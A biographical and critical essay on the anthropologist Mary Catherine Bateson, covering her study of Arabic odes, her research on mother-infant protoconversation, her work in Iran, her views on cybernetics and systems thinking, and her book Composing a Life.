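# Mary Catherine Bateson: anthropologist, linguist and writer on cybernetics

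## Her life and career

Mary Catherine Bateson (December 8, 1939 – January 2, 2021) was an American linguist, cultural anthropologist and writer. She trained in Arabic, did early research on vocal exchanges between mothers and very young infants, and taught in the United States, the Philippines and Iran. From the 1980s she wrote mainly for general readers. Her best-known book, *Composing a Life* (1989), is about five women, including herself. Her parents were the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and through them she grew up close to the beginnings of cybernetics. Late in life she argued for the subject and made a few remarks about artificial intelligence.

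The American Anthropological Association's death notice, *Mary Catherine Bateson, 1939-2021*, calls her impact on the field "immeasurable". Psychologists who study infants still cite work she did around 1970, and they took from it the word "protoconversation", which is now a standard term in their field.

### A childhood near the Macy conferences

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, especially how systems regulate themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room's temperature roughly steady by turning the furnace on when the room cools and off when it warms. The field took shape at the Macy conferences, which the Macy Foundation sponsored from 1946 to 1953 and in which both of Bateson's parents took part. Bateson later recalled the conferences as lasting about twenty years, but they lasted seven, from when she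 was six until she was thirteen. Perhaps she remembered them as longer because the talk at home continued after they ended.

Her parents had married in 1936 and gone straight to Bali for two years of joint fieldwork, which produced a detailed photographic analysis of Balinese life. Mead went on to become a public figure as well as a museum curator. According to *first and second order cybernetics* (2018), a reprint of a 1976 magazine interview with the couple, Gregory Bateson worked after the conferences with schizophrenics, alcoholics, artists, dolphins and students, looking for what they had in common. A child could pick up the habit of looking for one pattern in very different material without learning the mathematics. Something like it appears in Mary Catherine Bateson's own early research, though she seldom called it cybernetics at the time.

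### Arabic odes

Bateson received her BA in 1960 from Radcliffe, the women's college attached to Harvard, and her PhD in linguistics and Middle Eastern studies from Harvard in 1963. She then taught Arabic at Harvard until 1966 and published a handbook of the language in 1967. Her dissertation was on linguistic patterns in pre-Islamic Arabic poetry. It grew into *Structural Continuity in Poetry* (1970), a study of five odes from the Mu'allaqat, the most famous collection of that poetry.

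These poems are difficult for a linguist to study. Poets composed them orally, and reciters passed them on, sometimes changing them. According to *The Mu‘allaqāt*, a survey of the scholarship, nobody began writing this poetry down before the end of the first Islamic century, and editors have never fully agreed whether the collection holds seven, nine or ten odes. The typical ode also changes subject abruptly. The poet stops at a deserted campsite, remembers a lost love, rides off across the desert, and ends by praising a patron or turning to another subject. The British Arabist R. A. Nicholson thought that such a poem had no organic unity and compared its parts to pearls of different sizes on one string.

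Bateson looked in the language for what connects the lines of a poem. She gave one chapter to "phonological deviation" (departures from the usual pattern of sounds) and another to "morphological repetition" (the recurrence of grammatical forms). Repeated forms are unusually easy to hear in Arabic, because the language builds most of its words by setting a root of consonants into a fixed frame of vowels. *Kātib* (writer) and *ṭālib* (student) have unrelated roots but the same shape, and a poet can use such words to link lines that have no theme in common. Another chapter covers order, and the conclusion is titled "The Span of Pattern". She printed the texts at the back, with what she called stylistic maps of them.

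Any such method is difficult because it needs a norm against which to measure deviation. Bateson held that the odes were in an elevated diction remote from everyday speech, and several scholars agree with her; the German Arabist Karl Vollers had compared it to Homeric Greek. Others think the poets used something close to the dialects of their own tribes. No transcript of ordinary speech from the period exists, so scholars counting unusual sounds can compare the poetry only with other poetry or with later Arabic.

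The sharpest published objection was to Bateson's view of the odes' opening sections, which she had written that the poet includes "as a necessary formality, like the correct form of greeting". Abu-Deeb (1975), in *Towards A Structural Analysis of Pre-Islamic Poetry*, set out to read the odes as the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had read myths, as arrangements of opposed ideas. On that reading, the campsite at the opening carries much of the poem's meaning. Abu-Deeb called Bateson's view extreme and said it could only do harm, because it hides the individual poet's imagination. He also said she was wrong to treat the campsite as part of the love section, which the medieval critic Ibn Qutayba had listed separately. He did allow that her book offered interesting examples of how to analyse this poetry.

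That is a fair criticism of one of her opinions, but it doesn't bear on the sound patterns. Stetkevych, in *From Jāhiliyyah to Badīciyyah*, starts from the view that rhetorical devices in oral poetry served memory, since reciters without a written text needed lines they could remember by sound. If so, a linguistic continuity of the kind Bateson looked for might be real and still tell us rather little about artistic unity.

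### From Manila to the nursery

Bateson then changed disciplines, teaching anthropology from 1966 to 1968 at the Ateneo de Manila University in the Philippines, where she also studied Tagalog. In 1968 she helped the businessman Sixto K. Roxas organise a sociology seminar on what future residents would need from a new housing development in Marikina, near Manila.

Back in Massachusetts, she spent a year at Brandeis University as a research fellow in psychology and philosophy. Then, from 1969 to 1971, she was a visiting professor of anthropology at Northeastern University and also held a research job at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At MIT she joined a group of engineers and linguists who studied human speech, partly in the hope of letting people communicate with machines by voice. Her own research there was on infants who could not yet talk.

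Margaret Bullowa, a colleague in the group, had filmed and taped children at home for half an hour at a time, with the camera on the infant, while mother and baby went about their usual routine. Bateson noticed that some passages looked like conversation. Mother and infant held each other's gaze and took turns making sounds, though only the mother could talk. Bateson called these passages "proto-conversations" and published a first analysis in 1971 in *Speech Communication*, the group's chapter in an MIT progress report.

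The small sample consisted of five sequences from one mother and one infant, recorded when the baby was between 49 and 105 days old, with 284 utterances in all. Bateson had found similar sequences in two other pairs but had not yet analysed them. She included only sequences in which both partners made frequent sounds other than crying and sustained eye contact, with no feeding, bathing or dressing that might distort the timing.

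Bateson then measured the time from the start of one utterance to the start of the next. The average interval was 2.15 seconds when the mother spoke after an utterance of her own and 1.43 seconds when she spoke after the baby. The mother said something, often a question, and waited for an answer before trying again. The baby's intervals were also longer after its own utterances than after the mother's, at 1.53 seconds against 1.37, but that difference was not statistically significant.

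A second test asked whether the two really alternated or merely made a lot of noise in the same room. The mother produced 54% of the utterances and the infant 46%. If each utterance had come from one or the other at random in those proportions, the chance of a run of exactly *n* maternal utterances would be 0.54 multiplied by itself *n* times, then by 0.46 for the infant's sound that ends the run. Her colleague D. H. Klatt worked out how to turn such probabilities into expected numbers of runs, which Bateson set against the actual ones:

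| Utterances in a row | Mother: observed | Mother: expected | Infant: observed | Infant: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 33.4 | 62 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 18.0 | 19 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.7 | 7 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 6.3 | 0 | 3.5 |

The mother made a single utterance and then gave way to the baby about twice as often as chance would predict. The difference was significant well beyond the 1% level, and Bateson concluded that "mother and infant vocalize by turns". She also noticed that the baby often made two similar sounds about 0.8 seconds apart, and suggested that each pair might be one utterance, which would make the alternation even more regular.

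The result holds for the stretches of interaction Bateson picked because both partners were vocalizing and looking at each other. It is weak evidence of how much of an infant's day is spent in such exchanges. She also recorded occasions when the mother took up the posture and tried the usual phrases, but the infant did not respond.

Bateson was interested in the exchange itself. Earlier researchers had shown that an adult could get a baby to make more sounds by rewarding each one with a smile, a touch or a word. She objected that by making the adult's response automatic and adding up the baby's sounds, they missed how each partner affects the other. She never used the word "feedback" in the report, but a cybernetician would make the same objection. She borrowed the idea of "phatic communion", talk whose point is to affirm contact, from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. On that view,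 a mother's exchange with a two-month-old baby could count as equivalent to an adult conversation, even though the baby had nothing to report. The idea is similar to her remark about the poets and their correct form of greeting.

### What infancy researchers made of it

Bateson expanded on the work in a 1975 paper, "Mother-Infant Exchanges: The Epigenesis of Conversational Interaction", and in a personal account of the research in 1979. In biology, epigenesis is development in stages, each building on the one before. Applied to speech, the term implies that a child learns to take part in conversation before learning to use words.

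Colwyn Trevarthen, a psychologist at Edinburgh, became the leading theorist of primary intersubjectivity, his term for the sharing of attention and feeling between an infant and one other person. In *Learning about Ourselves, from Children*, he groups Bateson's papers with several findings of the 1970s about the social abilities of very young infants, and recalls that many psychologists refused to accept the evidence. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022) note in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* that Trevarthen credited Bateson with discovering protoconversation. They use her work as a step in their argument that a child could not learn words at around twelve months without this earlier sharing of attention and feeling. They also describe later evidence that caregivers take turns with a baby's speech-like sounds but not with its cries, even in the first three months. Bateson's data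 could not have shown this, because she had left out crying.

Forty years later, Gratier, Devouche and colleagues (2015) reported a much larger test in *Early development of turn-taking in vocal interaction between mothers and infants*. They recorded 51 mothers and infants aged 8 to 21 weeks and analysed about 90 minutes of sound. About 73% of the infants' vocalizations were part of turn-taking, which in their count included overlaps. The share was higher among the younger infants (79%) than the older ones (62%), so there was no sign that the ability grows over these months. The exchanges were also less orderly than those Bateson described. Nearly a third of the infants' sounds overlapped with the mother's, and half of the mothers' utterances followed another of their own.

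Researchers still disagree about how active infants are in these exchanges. Bateson had considered the possibility that a mother could produce a passable conversation alone by timing her remarks to fall between the baby's sounds. *The Origin of Protoconversation* describes an assumption among some researchers that the mother sustains the exchange at the youngest ages, while the infant still has to learn to be an active partner. Gratier and colleagues think infants are active from the start, and point out how often infants began a round of turn-taking. In support, they cite Bateson as having shown that both partners answer each other faster than they repeat themselves. In her 1971 report, at least, the result for the infant was not statistically significant. They also give the baby's age as 6 to 13 weeks, slightly younger than in that report. The later evidence for an active infant is stronger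 than Bateson's, and her claim to have been first does not depend on it. More recently, *It's Daddy's Turn! Development of Turn‐Taking in Infant‐Father Interactions* examines fathers, whom most earlier studies had left out.

### Iran, and the books for general readers

Bateson left the field she had helped to open. In 1972 she published *Our Own Metaphor*, her account of a conference her father had convened, and went to Tehran, where she organised a group to study Iranian national character. Such studies, which Mead had helped to establish in the 1940s, try to describe the habits of feeling and conduct that a nation's people share. Bateson's *At Home in Iran* appeared in 1974. After another year at Northeastern, she returned to Tehran as professor of anthropology and dean of graduate studies at Damavand College (1975–77). She was then professor and dean of social science and humanities at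 the University of Northern Iran in Babolsar, on the Caspian coast, until 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution.

By then she was working as an anthropologist and had twice been a dean. She had moved into anthropology gradually, from studying patterns inside a text to patterns between two people and then, in the Iranian project, patterns in a whole society, where counting utterances was no longer much help. Mead died in 1978 and Gregory Bateson in 1980. Their daughter took over as president of the Institute for Intercultural Studies in New York in 1979 and held the post until 2010. After a year as a visiting scholar at Harvard, she moved in 1980 to Amherst College, where she was professor of anthropology until 1986 and dean of the faculty for the first three years. In *Composing a Life* she described how she lost the deanship.

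*With a Daughter's Eye* (1984), her memoir of her parents, changed her readership. The Ikeda Center, a peace-education centre in Massachusetts, identifies the memoir in its short profile *Mary Catherine Bateson* as the impetus for her later books on how people make sense of their lives. She also finished *Angels Fear* (1987), which her father had left incomplete, and wrote *Thinking AIDS* (1988) with the biologist Richard Goldsby.

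Her longest appointment was as Clarence J. Robinson Professor of Anthropology and English at George Mason University in Virginia, but sources disagree about the dates. George Mason University's *In Memoriam* and Penguin Random House's *Mary Catherine Bateson* both give 1987 to 2002. The reference entry *Bateson, Mary Catherine* gives 1986 to 2002, and Edge's *Mary Catherine Bateson*, a profile on a website for scientists and writers, puts her retirement in 2004. The employer's dates are preferable, and an older Edge profile offers some support for them. It describes her as "recently retired" and teaching at the Harvard Graduate School of Education, and it lists her latest book as *Full Circles, Overlapping Lives* (2000) rather than the one she published in 2004.

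She continued to work after retiring. She sat on advisory boards concerned with climate change, and in the autumn of 2006 became a visiting scholar at Boston College's Sloan Center on Aging & Work, where her subject was later life, a stage she had reached herself. She died in New Hampshire in January 2021, at 81. The Schlesinger Library at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute holds her papers.

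## What she meant by cybernetics and systems thinking

Bateson thought of cybernetics as a way of understanding how a whole keeps its balance, and was much less interested in machines. Her plainest account came late, in *How to Be a Systems Thinker* (Bateson, 2018), a conversation for Edge. In it she recalled an aquarium her father helped her set up when she was a child. She learned from it to look at how the creatures depended on each other, instead of listing what was in the tank. Her father never told her that this was cybernetics, and if he had, she said, "I think I would have walked out on him."

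Bateson used "systems theory" to mean the study of wholes through the relations among their parts. She treated it as one side of cybernetics and computer science as the other.

### Feedback and the arms race

Feedback occurs when the result of an action affects the next one. Negative feedback corrects a deviation and steadies a system, as a thermostat does. Positive feedback amplifies a change. Bateson complained that most Americans take "positive feedback" to mean praise, when it only means doing more of the same. Doing more of the same is harmful when someone is taking heroin or quarrelling with a neighbour.

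Her main example was an arms race. One nation feels threatened and buys a few tanks, its rival sees them and buys a lot more, and the first nation has to buy again. Gregory Bateson had noticed a similar pattern in the 1930s among the Iatmul of New Guinea. He coined the word "schismogenesis" for a division between people or groups that grows because each side reacts to the other.

An example with invented figures, not Bateson's, shows the difference between the two kinds of feedback. Suppose that two countries take turns, and each answers the other's arsenal with one 20% larger. If the first arsenal has 100 weapons, the next three have 120, 144 and 173. After *n* replies the latest arsenal is 100 × 1.2ⁿ, so it doubles about every four replies, although neither country wants more than a modest lead. Now suppose that a country with 180 weapons has agreed to a ceiling of 100 and closes half the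 remaining gap each year. Its arsenal falls to 140, then 120, then 110. The gap after *n* years is 80 × 0.5ⁿ, and each cut is smaller than the last because less remains to correct.

Reversing one link in a self-reinforcing loop makes it self-correcting. Gregory Bateson (1972) explained this in his collected essays, *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, with the governor of a steam engine. The faster the engine runs, the wider the governor's weights swing out, and the less fuel the engine gets. Mary Catherine Bateson's remedy for the arms race also reverses one link. A nation that sees its rival buying tanks gets rid of some of its own. The theory of feedback can't settle whether a real rival would then calm down or attack, because that depends on the rival.

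She also said that schismogenesis is "now called 'positive feedback'", which slightly oversimplifies. Unchecked population growth is also positive feedback, but it has no opposing sides. Her father listed both as examples of runaway change.

Second-order cybernetics is cybernetics applied to itself, so that observers study their own part in what they observe. Bateson credited the idea to Mead, who asked the founders of the field whether they were looking at their own process of inventing, publishing and explaining it. Bateson traced Mead's question to participant observation, in which anthropologists join in the life they are studying while watching themselves do so. Somebody could always observe the observer, and Bateson acknowledged this regress, saying only, "I guess you get used to that."

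### Conscious purpose

Gregory Bateson thought people are so bad at seeing loops because of "conscious purpose", his term for goal-directed thinking in which a person sees the route to an end but misses the wider system it disturbs. He set out the argument in 1968 in a position paper of twenty numbered points, and more loosely in a London lecture.

He began with living systems. A body, a society and a forest all contain parts that would grow exponentially if nothing checked them. Every species in an oak wood can produce more young than it needs to replace itself, and any species that lost this ability would die out. The wood stays roughly the same because other feedback loops limit this growth.

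However, holding one thing steady means changing something else. Under Prohibition, as he told it, American society kept up its supply of alcohol by producing a new profession, bootlegging. The police then changed to control the bootleggers. When repeal came up, the bootleggers and possibly the police could be expected to favour keeping the ban. A disturbance can spread a long way like this, and the system can come to depend on it.

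Some limits are also much worse than others. A buildup of carbon dioxide, which is fairly harmless, makes people breathe harder before oxygen runs short. A diver who learns to ignore that signal is in danger. In the same way, a population limited only by starvation ends up half-starved, on land it has overgrazed.

Gregory Bateson then argued that consciousness receives only a small selection of what happens in the rest of the mind, and could never receive everything. A television set that showed all its own workings on the screen would need extra circuits to report them, and then more circuits to report on those. The same reasoning suggests an answer to the regress in second-order cybernetics, which is that observers can study some of their own part in what they observe, but never all of it.

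He thought that purpose largely determines what gets selected. Someone who wants D sees that B leads to C and C leads to D, and so does B. If causes run in circles, this person has seen only an arc of one. His example was medicine. Doctors wanted to get rid of polio, found a vaccine, and moved their money and effort to cancer. He thought medicine had therefore become a "bag of tricks", some of them very valuable, with little knowledge of the body as a self-correcting whole.

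People have probably thought like this for a million years. He worried that modern technology now lets them act on a partial view with pesticides and weapons. Organisations make the problem worse, because a person who enters the company boardroom is supposed to think only of the company's purposes. He suggested love, the arts, contact with animals and the natural world, and religion as correctives, because they all engage more of the mind than its conscious part.

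The step from selection to distortion is the weakest in Gregory Bateson's argument. Someone's purpose can be to understand a loop, as it is for ecologists and was for him. He also admitted that "very little is known" about how the mind selects what reaches consciousness. He gave good reasons to expect the mistake to be common, but he did not prove that conscious minds have to make it.

Guddemi (2010), in *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, a sympathetic restatement of the position paper, takes up a different objection. Gregory Bateson applied the word "homeostasis", meaning the self-regulation that keeps an organism alive, to societies and ecosystems as well. Critics, some of them anthropologists influenced by Marxism, distrust this because people have long defended hierarchy by comparing society to a body. An ecosystem or a culture also lacks the clear boundary of an organism. Guddemi answers that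 Gregory Bateson thought the boundary of any system depends on the observer's purposes, and suggests replacing "homeostasis" with a looser term. This change would weaken the argument very little, since the argument relies on loops and not on the comparison with an organism.

Ecologists have moved away from the idea that an ecosystem has a single natural balance. Guddemi describes the work of C. S. Holling and his colleagues, who held that ecosystems can have several stable states and may shift abruptly between them. Gregory Bateson's model partly allowed for this, because he expected runaways as well as corrections. Mary Catherine Bateson's later talk of keeping things in balance sounds closer to the older idea of a single balance.

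### Burg Wartenstein and *Our Own Metaphor*

The position paper was for a conference on the effects of conscious purpose on human adaptation, which Gregory Bateson chaired from July 17 to 24, 1968, at Burg Wartenstein in Austria. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which supports anthropology, sponsored the conference. The participants, who included Mary Catherine Bateson, then 28, came from cybernetics, ecology, anthropology, education and the humanities.

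*Steps to an Ecology of Mind* announced in a footnote that she would edit the proceedings of the whole conference, to be published as *Our Own Metaphor*. Instead, Knopf published a book in 1972 that she subtitled "A Personal Account". Guddemi notes that no proceedings volume ever appeared. According to the publisher's synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, she "observed and interpreted" the meeting.

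A personal account suited the subject because she could show how the participants affected each other and could include herself, much as Mead had recommended. The drawback is that later readers depend heavily on the version of the discussions given by one participant, who was the chairman's daughter.

The title comes from Gregory Bateson's remark that "we are our own metaphor". Laetus in Praesens' *Challenges to Comprehension Implied by the Logo* quotes a passage from the book in which he explained the remark through poetry. He said a poem maps a set of relationships onto a complexity in ourselves that we can't ordinarily reach, which he called a "mapping from complexity to complexity". In other words, a person is a system of many interdependent parts and can use that fact to understand another such system, like a forest.

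His daughter, who had written her dissertation on poetry, kept the idea for the rest of her life. In 2018 Bateson called the body an "analog machine" that we carry around, in which a problem in one organ eventually upsets the others. She also knew that metaphors can mislead. Americans talk of a war on poverty, she said, but poverty isn't something you can defeat, and she thought the war on poverty had failed partly for that reason. Her comparison of society to a body needs the same caution, for the reasons Guddemi's critics give.

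The Burg Wartenstein conference probably changed her view of the environment too. Answering a question from Edge in 2008, Bateson said she had first grasped the danger of environmental destruction at "a conference in 1968", where she also first heard of the greenhouse effect. She didn't name the conference, but the year and subject match.

Gregory Bateson organised a sequel at the same place in July 1969, which his daughter also attended. The fifteen participants in the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *The Moral and Aesthetic Structure of Human Adaptation* were at this sequel, whereas *Our Own Metaphor* is about the 1968 meeting.

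### *Angels Fear*

Religion, the last of Gregory Bateson's correctives, is the subject of *Angels Fear: Towards an Epistemology of the Sacred* (1987), which he left unfinished when he died. His daughter edited the book, wrote chapters of her own and placed "metalogues" among his. These are imagined conversations between a father and a daughter, a form he had used in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. Epistemology is the study of how we know what we know, and Mary Catherine Bateson also used the word for a person's or a culture's habits of knowing.

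The underlying idea is that religious thinking may hold some knowledge of whole systems that purposeful thinking misses. In 2018 she gave the Greek gods as an example. They marry, quarrel and have children, so a Greek could use what everyone knows about sisters, cousins and aunts to think about the weather, the crops or relations with other states. A family is a good model of how things affect each other, although it doesn't help much in predicting the weather.

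### Gadgets and systems

In her seventies, Bateson applied this way of thinking to the history of cybernetics. She argued that people had taken the devices and neglected the systems theory, choosing, as she put it in 2018, "marketable gadgets in preference to a deeper understanding of the world". She said then that she had come back to systems theory only two or three years before, but she again misremembered. She had given two speeches about it in 2014, and by then she already held the American Society for Cybernetics' Norbert Wiener medal.

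Bateson had childhood memories of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics after the Greek word for a steersman. In her keynote to a June 2014 conference about him, published in shortened form in Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener* (2017), she described a strange-looking man who would turn up unannounced at a summer house in New Hampshire, talk and talk about some new idea, and then disappear. She had respected his ideas but been exasperated by his poor sense of when and how to communicate them.

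As an adult, she admired him for worrying about what his work would do to people. He had feared that it would cause unemployment and make war more destructive, and that gadgetry would crowd out a new way of seeing the world. "He was right," she said. She thought he had changed the mechanics of the world but doubted that he had changed how people think about it.

Her usual evidence was quick fixes, in which people take a short route to a goal while the rest of the circuit goes on working. Factories built taller smokestacks to get rid of smog, and the fumes travelled further and came down as acid rain. Governments tried to end drug addiction by punishing it, which she said doesn't work and creates jobs for police and prison guards. Her father told a similar story about Prohibition.

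She was less convincing when she widened the claim. In *Mary Catherine Bateson’s note of thanks (and warning) to the ASC*, which thanked the society for its medal, she wrote that its members could see the acidity of the oceans, unstable financial institutions, the rise of fundamentalism and the increase in diabetes as "examples of similar processes", and possibly as coupled. She didn't say what the common process was. Two problems can both get worse without the same kind of feedback loop driving them, and someone would have to trace each loop to find out.

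### Starting in childhood

Bateson wanted systems thinking to become common sense, and she once said that the time to learn cybernetics is kindergarten. In her abstract for a dinner speech in August 2014, on the American Society for Cybernetics' *Conference Dinner* page, she called for a deep change in people's basic habits of thinking and said graduate school was "far too late" for it.

The speech, published as Bateson (2016) in *Living in Cybernetics*, begins with the 1948 presidential election. Bateson was eight, and Mead had told her that she was going to vote for Truman. Bateson objected that everybody knew Dewey would win and asked why anyone would side with a loser. Mead answered that she generally agreed with the Democrats, but that a Dewey win wouldn't necessarily be bad. Bateson wanted her audience to notice how many of a culture's assumptions a child has absorbed by that age.

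The story illustrates well how early people learn to divide the world into winners and losers, but it is less useful for judging whether schools could teach them something else. Bateson learned the subject at home from two of its founders, whose colleagues visited regularly, and few kindergartens could offer that. But she pointed out that a systems thinker doesn't need much technical vocabulary, and most schools could afford an aquarium.

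Bateson also thought about how to reach adults. In *Systematic Thinking About How We Package Our Worries*, a short answer to Edge's annual question, Bateson (2013) suggested why people ignore some dangers. She thought people respond when a danger has a date. Many prepared for the Y2K computer bug, but knowledgeable people who expected the Shah of Iran to fall did nothing because nobody could say when it would happen. People also need to care about the victims, which they find easier with polar bears than with honey bees, and to know what will hurt them. She wrote that "global warming" sounded comfy, and that extreme weather that causes humanitarian disasters gets more attention.

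These observations rest on examples, and she herself called for research on the social psychology of fear. The Iranian example is also doubtful, since a programmer could fix a date field, but it is hard to see what most people who foresaw the Shah's fall could have done about it. But her advice conflicts with her larger aim. A danger with a date, a victim and one visible cause is the sort of arc that her father said conscious purpose cuts out of a circuit. A campaigner who follows her advice may win attention for the climate and leave the audience no better at thinking about systems.

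### How well the thesis holds up

Something like this happened to Bateson in 2018, when she said that "the cause of the Arab Spring was a five-year drought". In her account, families who couldn't feed themselves left their villages for the cities, found no jobs there, and "had revolutions". This fits Syria best, and drought may well have mattered there, but the uprisings began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread to Egypt, Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria. As an explanation of the whole Arab Spring, her account is the kind of single-cause explanation she taught others to distrust. It leaves out the governments people were rebelling against and the way each revolt encouraged the next, which was positive feedback.

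Her 2018 statement of the thesis about gadgets is also too strong. In her keynote four years earlier, she had said that systems theory "mainly now belongs to business schools and family therapy", so some fields had not neglected it. She had also advised the National Center for Atmospheric Research for several years, and by her own account the earth systems science done there built on cybernetics. Climate scientists need powerful computers for that work, so in at least one field the devices have helped to produce the deeper understanding.

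Engineers also kept using feedback. In the most familiar kind of machine learning, a program compares its output with the right answer and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. This is negative feedback, and it has led to some very marketable products.

Even the terms are used inconsistently. In the joint interview of 1976, her parents said that systems theory had spread in America instead of cybernetics, which sounds like the opposite of their daughter's complaint. But their explanation was much the same as hers. Mead said that Americans like mechanical machines, and Gregory Bateson added that they like tools.

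A narrower claim is more plausible, namely that specialists know systems theory but most of the public doesn't. Bateson's best evidence was the word "cyber", which now makes people think of a device rather than of how a system stays in balance. She never compared, say, what schools teach about computers with what they teach about feedback, so the claim is still an informed impression.

### Her standing among cyberneticians

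The American Society for Cybernetics, of which she had once been a trustee, gave her its medal and made her an honorary life fellow. Magnus Ramage and Karen Shipp gave her a chapter in *Systems Thinkers* (2009), their guide to the field's main figures. They describe her as a case of "documented embodiment", meaning that she absorbed systems ideas so deeply that they influenced all her thinking, and that she wrote at length about how this happened.

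In 2023 Frederick Steier and Jane Jorgenson edited a book of essays in her honour, *Mary Catherine Bateson: Compositions in Living Cybernetics*, with contributors from fields as varied as anthropology, design and spirituality. Its publisher credits her with bringing cybernetic insights to cultural anthropology. These tributes come from people who already cared about cybernetics, and they honour her for using and explaining its ideas, which came mostly from her parents' generation.

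## How she studied lives and learning

Most of Bateson's readers knew her for *Composing a Life* (1989) rather than for cybernetics. According to the *New York Times* obituary, quoted by ArtsJournal, she owed her renown to the book more than to her famous childhood or her scholarship. Its main idea is that people improvise their lives from whatever is at hand, and that an interruption can give them new material even when it also harms them.

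### From her parents' lives to her own

Bateson's interest in life histories went back to the 1960s. While teaching Arabic at Harvard, she volunteered to teach a section of the psychologist Erik Erikson's course on the human life cycle. In *Crossing Cultures*, another interview with Edge, Bateson (2000) recalled returning to the subject when she wrote about her parents.

That memoir, *With a Daughter's Eye* (1984), relies on her memory. Virginia (2022) notes that Bateson deliberately ignored her parents' papers and published works and interviewed none of their friends or colleagues. As a result, the chapters on her early childhood are impressionistic. Later chapters cover her adolescence, when she lived with Mead in New York and spent holidays with her father in California, and then analyse her parents' work. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the memoir intellectually stronger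 than a new biography of Mead by the journalist Jane Howard.

The anthropologist Edmund Leach, reviewing the same two books in *Middle American*, thought both were partly by-products of the 1983 scandal over Derek Freeman's published attack on Mead's early research in Samoa. The scandal may have affected how Bateson finished the memoir, but it can't have been why she began it, because she had agreed to write it before she went to Amherst in 1980.

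Writing about her parents also made Bateson think about how she had arranged her own life. Mead had organised her life around her profession and made her three marriages fit. Bateson had assumed that she would have a profession too, but had fitted it around their daughter and her husband's career, which took them to the Philippines and Iran. She later wrote that, with two such different parents, she had never looked for a single role model, and her next book compared several lives.

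### Composing, planning and juggling

In *Composing a Life*, Bateson compared living in a stable society to making a pot in a traditional form. The potter can vary the design a little but doesn't have to solve every problem for the first time. She thought Americans of her generation often had to find new solutions, especially women, who were trying to combine careers, marriage and children in ways their mothers had not.

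As a model for a life, Bateson preferred the knight errant, who finds his challenges along the way, to the hero of the Grail quest, who has to resist every side road. She compared the Grail quest to the usual advice to choose a career early, train for it and climb. People who compose their lives still have commitments, but they expect to revise them. Her objection to a fixed plan was mostly practical, because children can't know what jobs will exist when they grow up. In a 2006 interview with Patti Marxsen, *Mary Catherine Bateson on What It Means To Compose a Life*, she said that even a man who follows his father and grandfather into medicine will need new technologies and have to deal with managed care.

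Bateson thought that improvising takes practice. As a teenager she used to hear her cousin, the jazz flutist Jeremy Steig, playing with his friends in a back room and trying familiar phrases in different ways. The Arabic poets she studied at college also combined what they had memorised with what they made up for the occasion. Her most everyday example was a cook who has to feed unexpected guests from what is in the refrigerator. An experienced cook doesn't need a whole menu, because she knows which ingredients go together.

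Many women at the time said they were juggling. Bateson told the radio host Krista Tippett (2015), in *Living as an Improvisational Art*, that this was "a terribly anxiety-producing metaphor". NextTribe's *RIP Mary Catherine Bateson, Who Saw Great Value in Women's "Improvised Lives"* quotes her as saying in 1996, "If I try to juggle, I will drop something", and then listing her job, her child, her husband and her community. A juggler can hope at best to drop nothing, while a composer can combine the parts so that each adds to the others. Bateson asked, for instance, how caring for an infant might be like designing a computer program.

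Bateson mainly wanted a better metaphor to change how women judged themselves, though it couldn't give them more time. Some had told her they felt like failures because they had no consistent career, but as far as she could see they were working harder than their husbands and doing a pretty good job.

### Five lives

Bateson started thinking about the book in 1984. She chose four friends as its subjects, one at a time, from women she admired, and included herself as the fifth. Joan Erikson, who was married to Erik Erikson, was a dancer, jeweller and writer. Ellen Bassuk was a psychiatrist who studied homelessness. Alice d'Entremont was an electrical engineer who had designed equipment for the space station Skylab and later ran a technology company. Johnnetta Cole was an anthropologist who, soon after the project began, became the first black woman president of Spelman College, a historically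 black college in Atlanta.

She taped long interviews. D'Entremont stayed with her in New Hampshire for a week in the summer of 1987, and Bateson spent ten days with Cole at the president's house in Atlanta. She then looked for themes that recurred across the women's lives. Sometimes she compared all five women, and sometimes she approached a subject almost entirely through one of them. She wanted to avoid both heroic biography and surveys in which individuals disappear.

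She wrote that the five women were not a statistical sample. She checked that their stories were consistent and fitted what she knew of them, but didn't try to verify them further. She thought people compose their lives a second time in memory, by keeping the events that seem to lead somewhere and forgetting the rest. A woman who lost a job and later found a better one, for example, will probably remember the loss as a beginning. This is a good reason to study the stories, but it also makes them weak evidence about the effects of interruptions.

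Joan Erikson is the clearest example of what Bateson meant. She had trained as a dancer and dance teacher, but put that career, and others after it, second to her three children and her husband's work. When she took up jewellery, she worked in whatever corners of the house she could find. She asked a craftsman in Berkeley to let her use his workshop, and he refused. She said she didn't expect to be an apprentice and only wanted to learn a few skills, perhaps on Saturday mornings. He gave her a box of scraps and told her to make something. She did, and he asked when she could come.

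For about a year she brought him lists of things she needed to know. Then he left to teach and gave her his workbench and some of his tools, so she built a small workshop onto the garage. Several years later her designs were appearing in national exhibitions. She also wrote a book about beads, and in her eighties she published another, on wisdom and the senses.

After each obstacle, she used what it had left her. But she didn't choose most of the obstacles, and nobody can know what she would have done as a dancer with a career of her own. Bateson admired her as someone who "at least for her time, got it right", which leaves open the possibility that a later generation might want different terms.

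Bassuk's story is stronger evidence that an unwelcome turn can be useful. Teaching hospitals tended to give women the psychiatric jobs that men didn't want, such as running emergency services. Bassuk ran one in Boston, where she saw more and more chronically ill patients who had nobody to look after them. She became one of the first researchers to connect the closing of mental hospital wards with the rise in homelessness, partly because she worked where those patients turned up.

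At Harvard Observatory, D'Entremont declined to lead the engineering group for a Skylab experiment because she was preoccupied with emotional matters. Her own part of the work succeeded, but the project failed, and Harvard sent up a lead box in place of its experiment. She concluded that she had treated the work as a puzzle and had not thought about what it meant to other people. The experience started her interest in management.

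Bateson concluded from these lives that continuity had become the exception in America. Women had more practice with discontinuity because of childbirth, changing family duties and moves for their husbands' jobs, so men whose careers were becoming less secure could learn from them. She also argued that care belongs in any account of achievement, and that studying a woman's work apart from her family obscures the pattern that connects the two.

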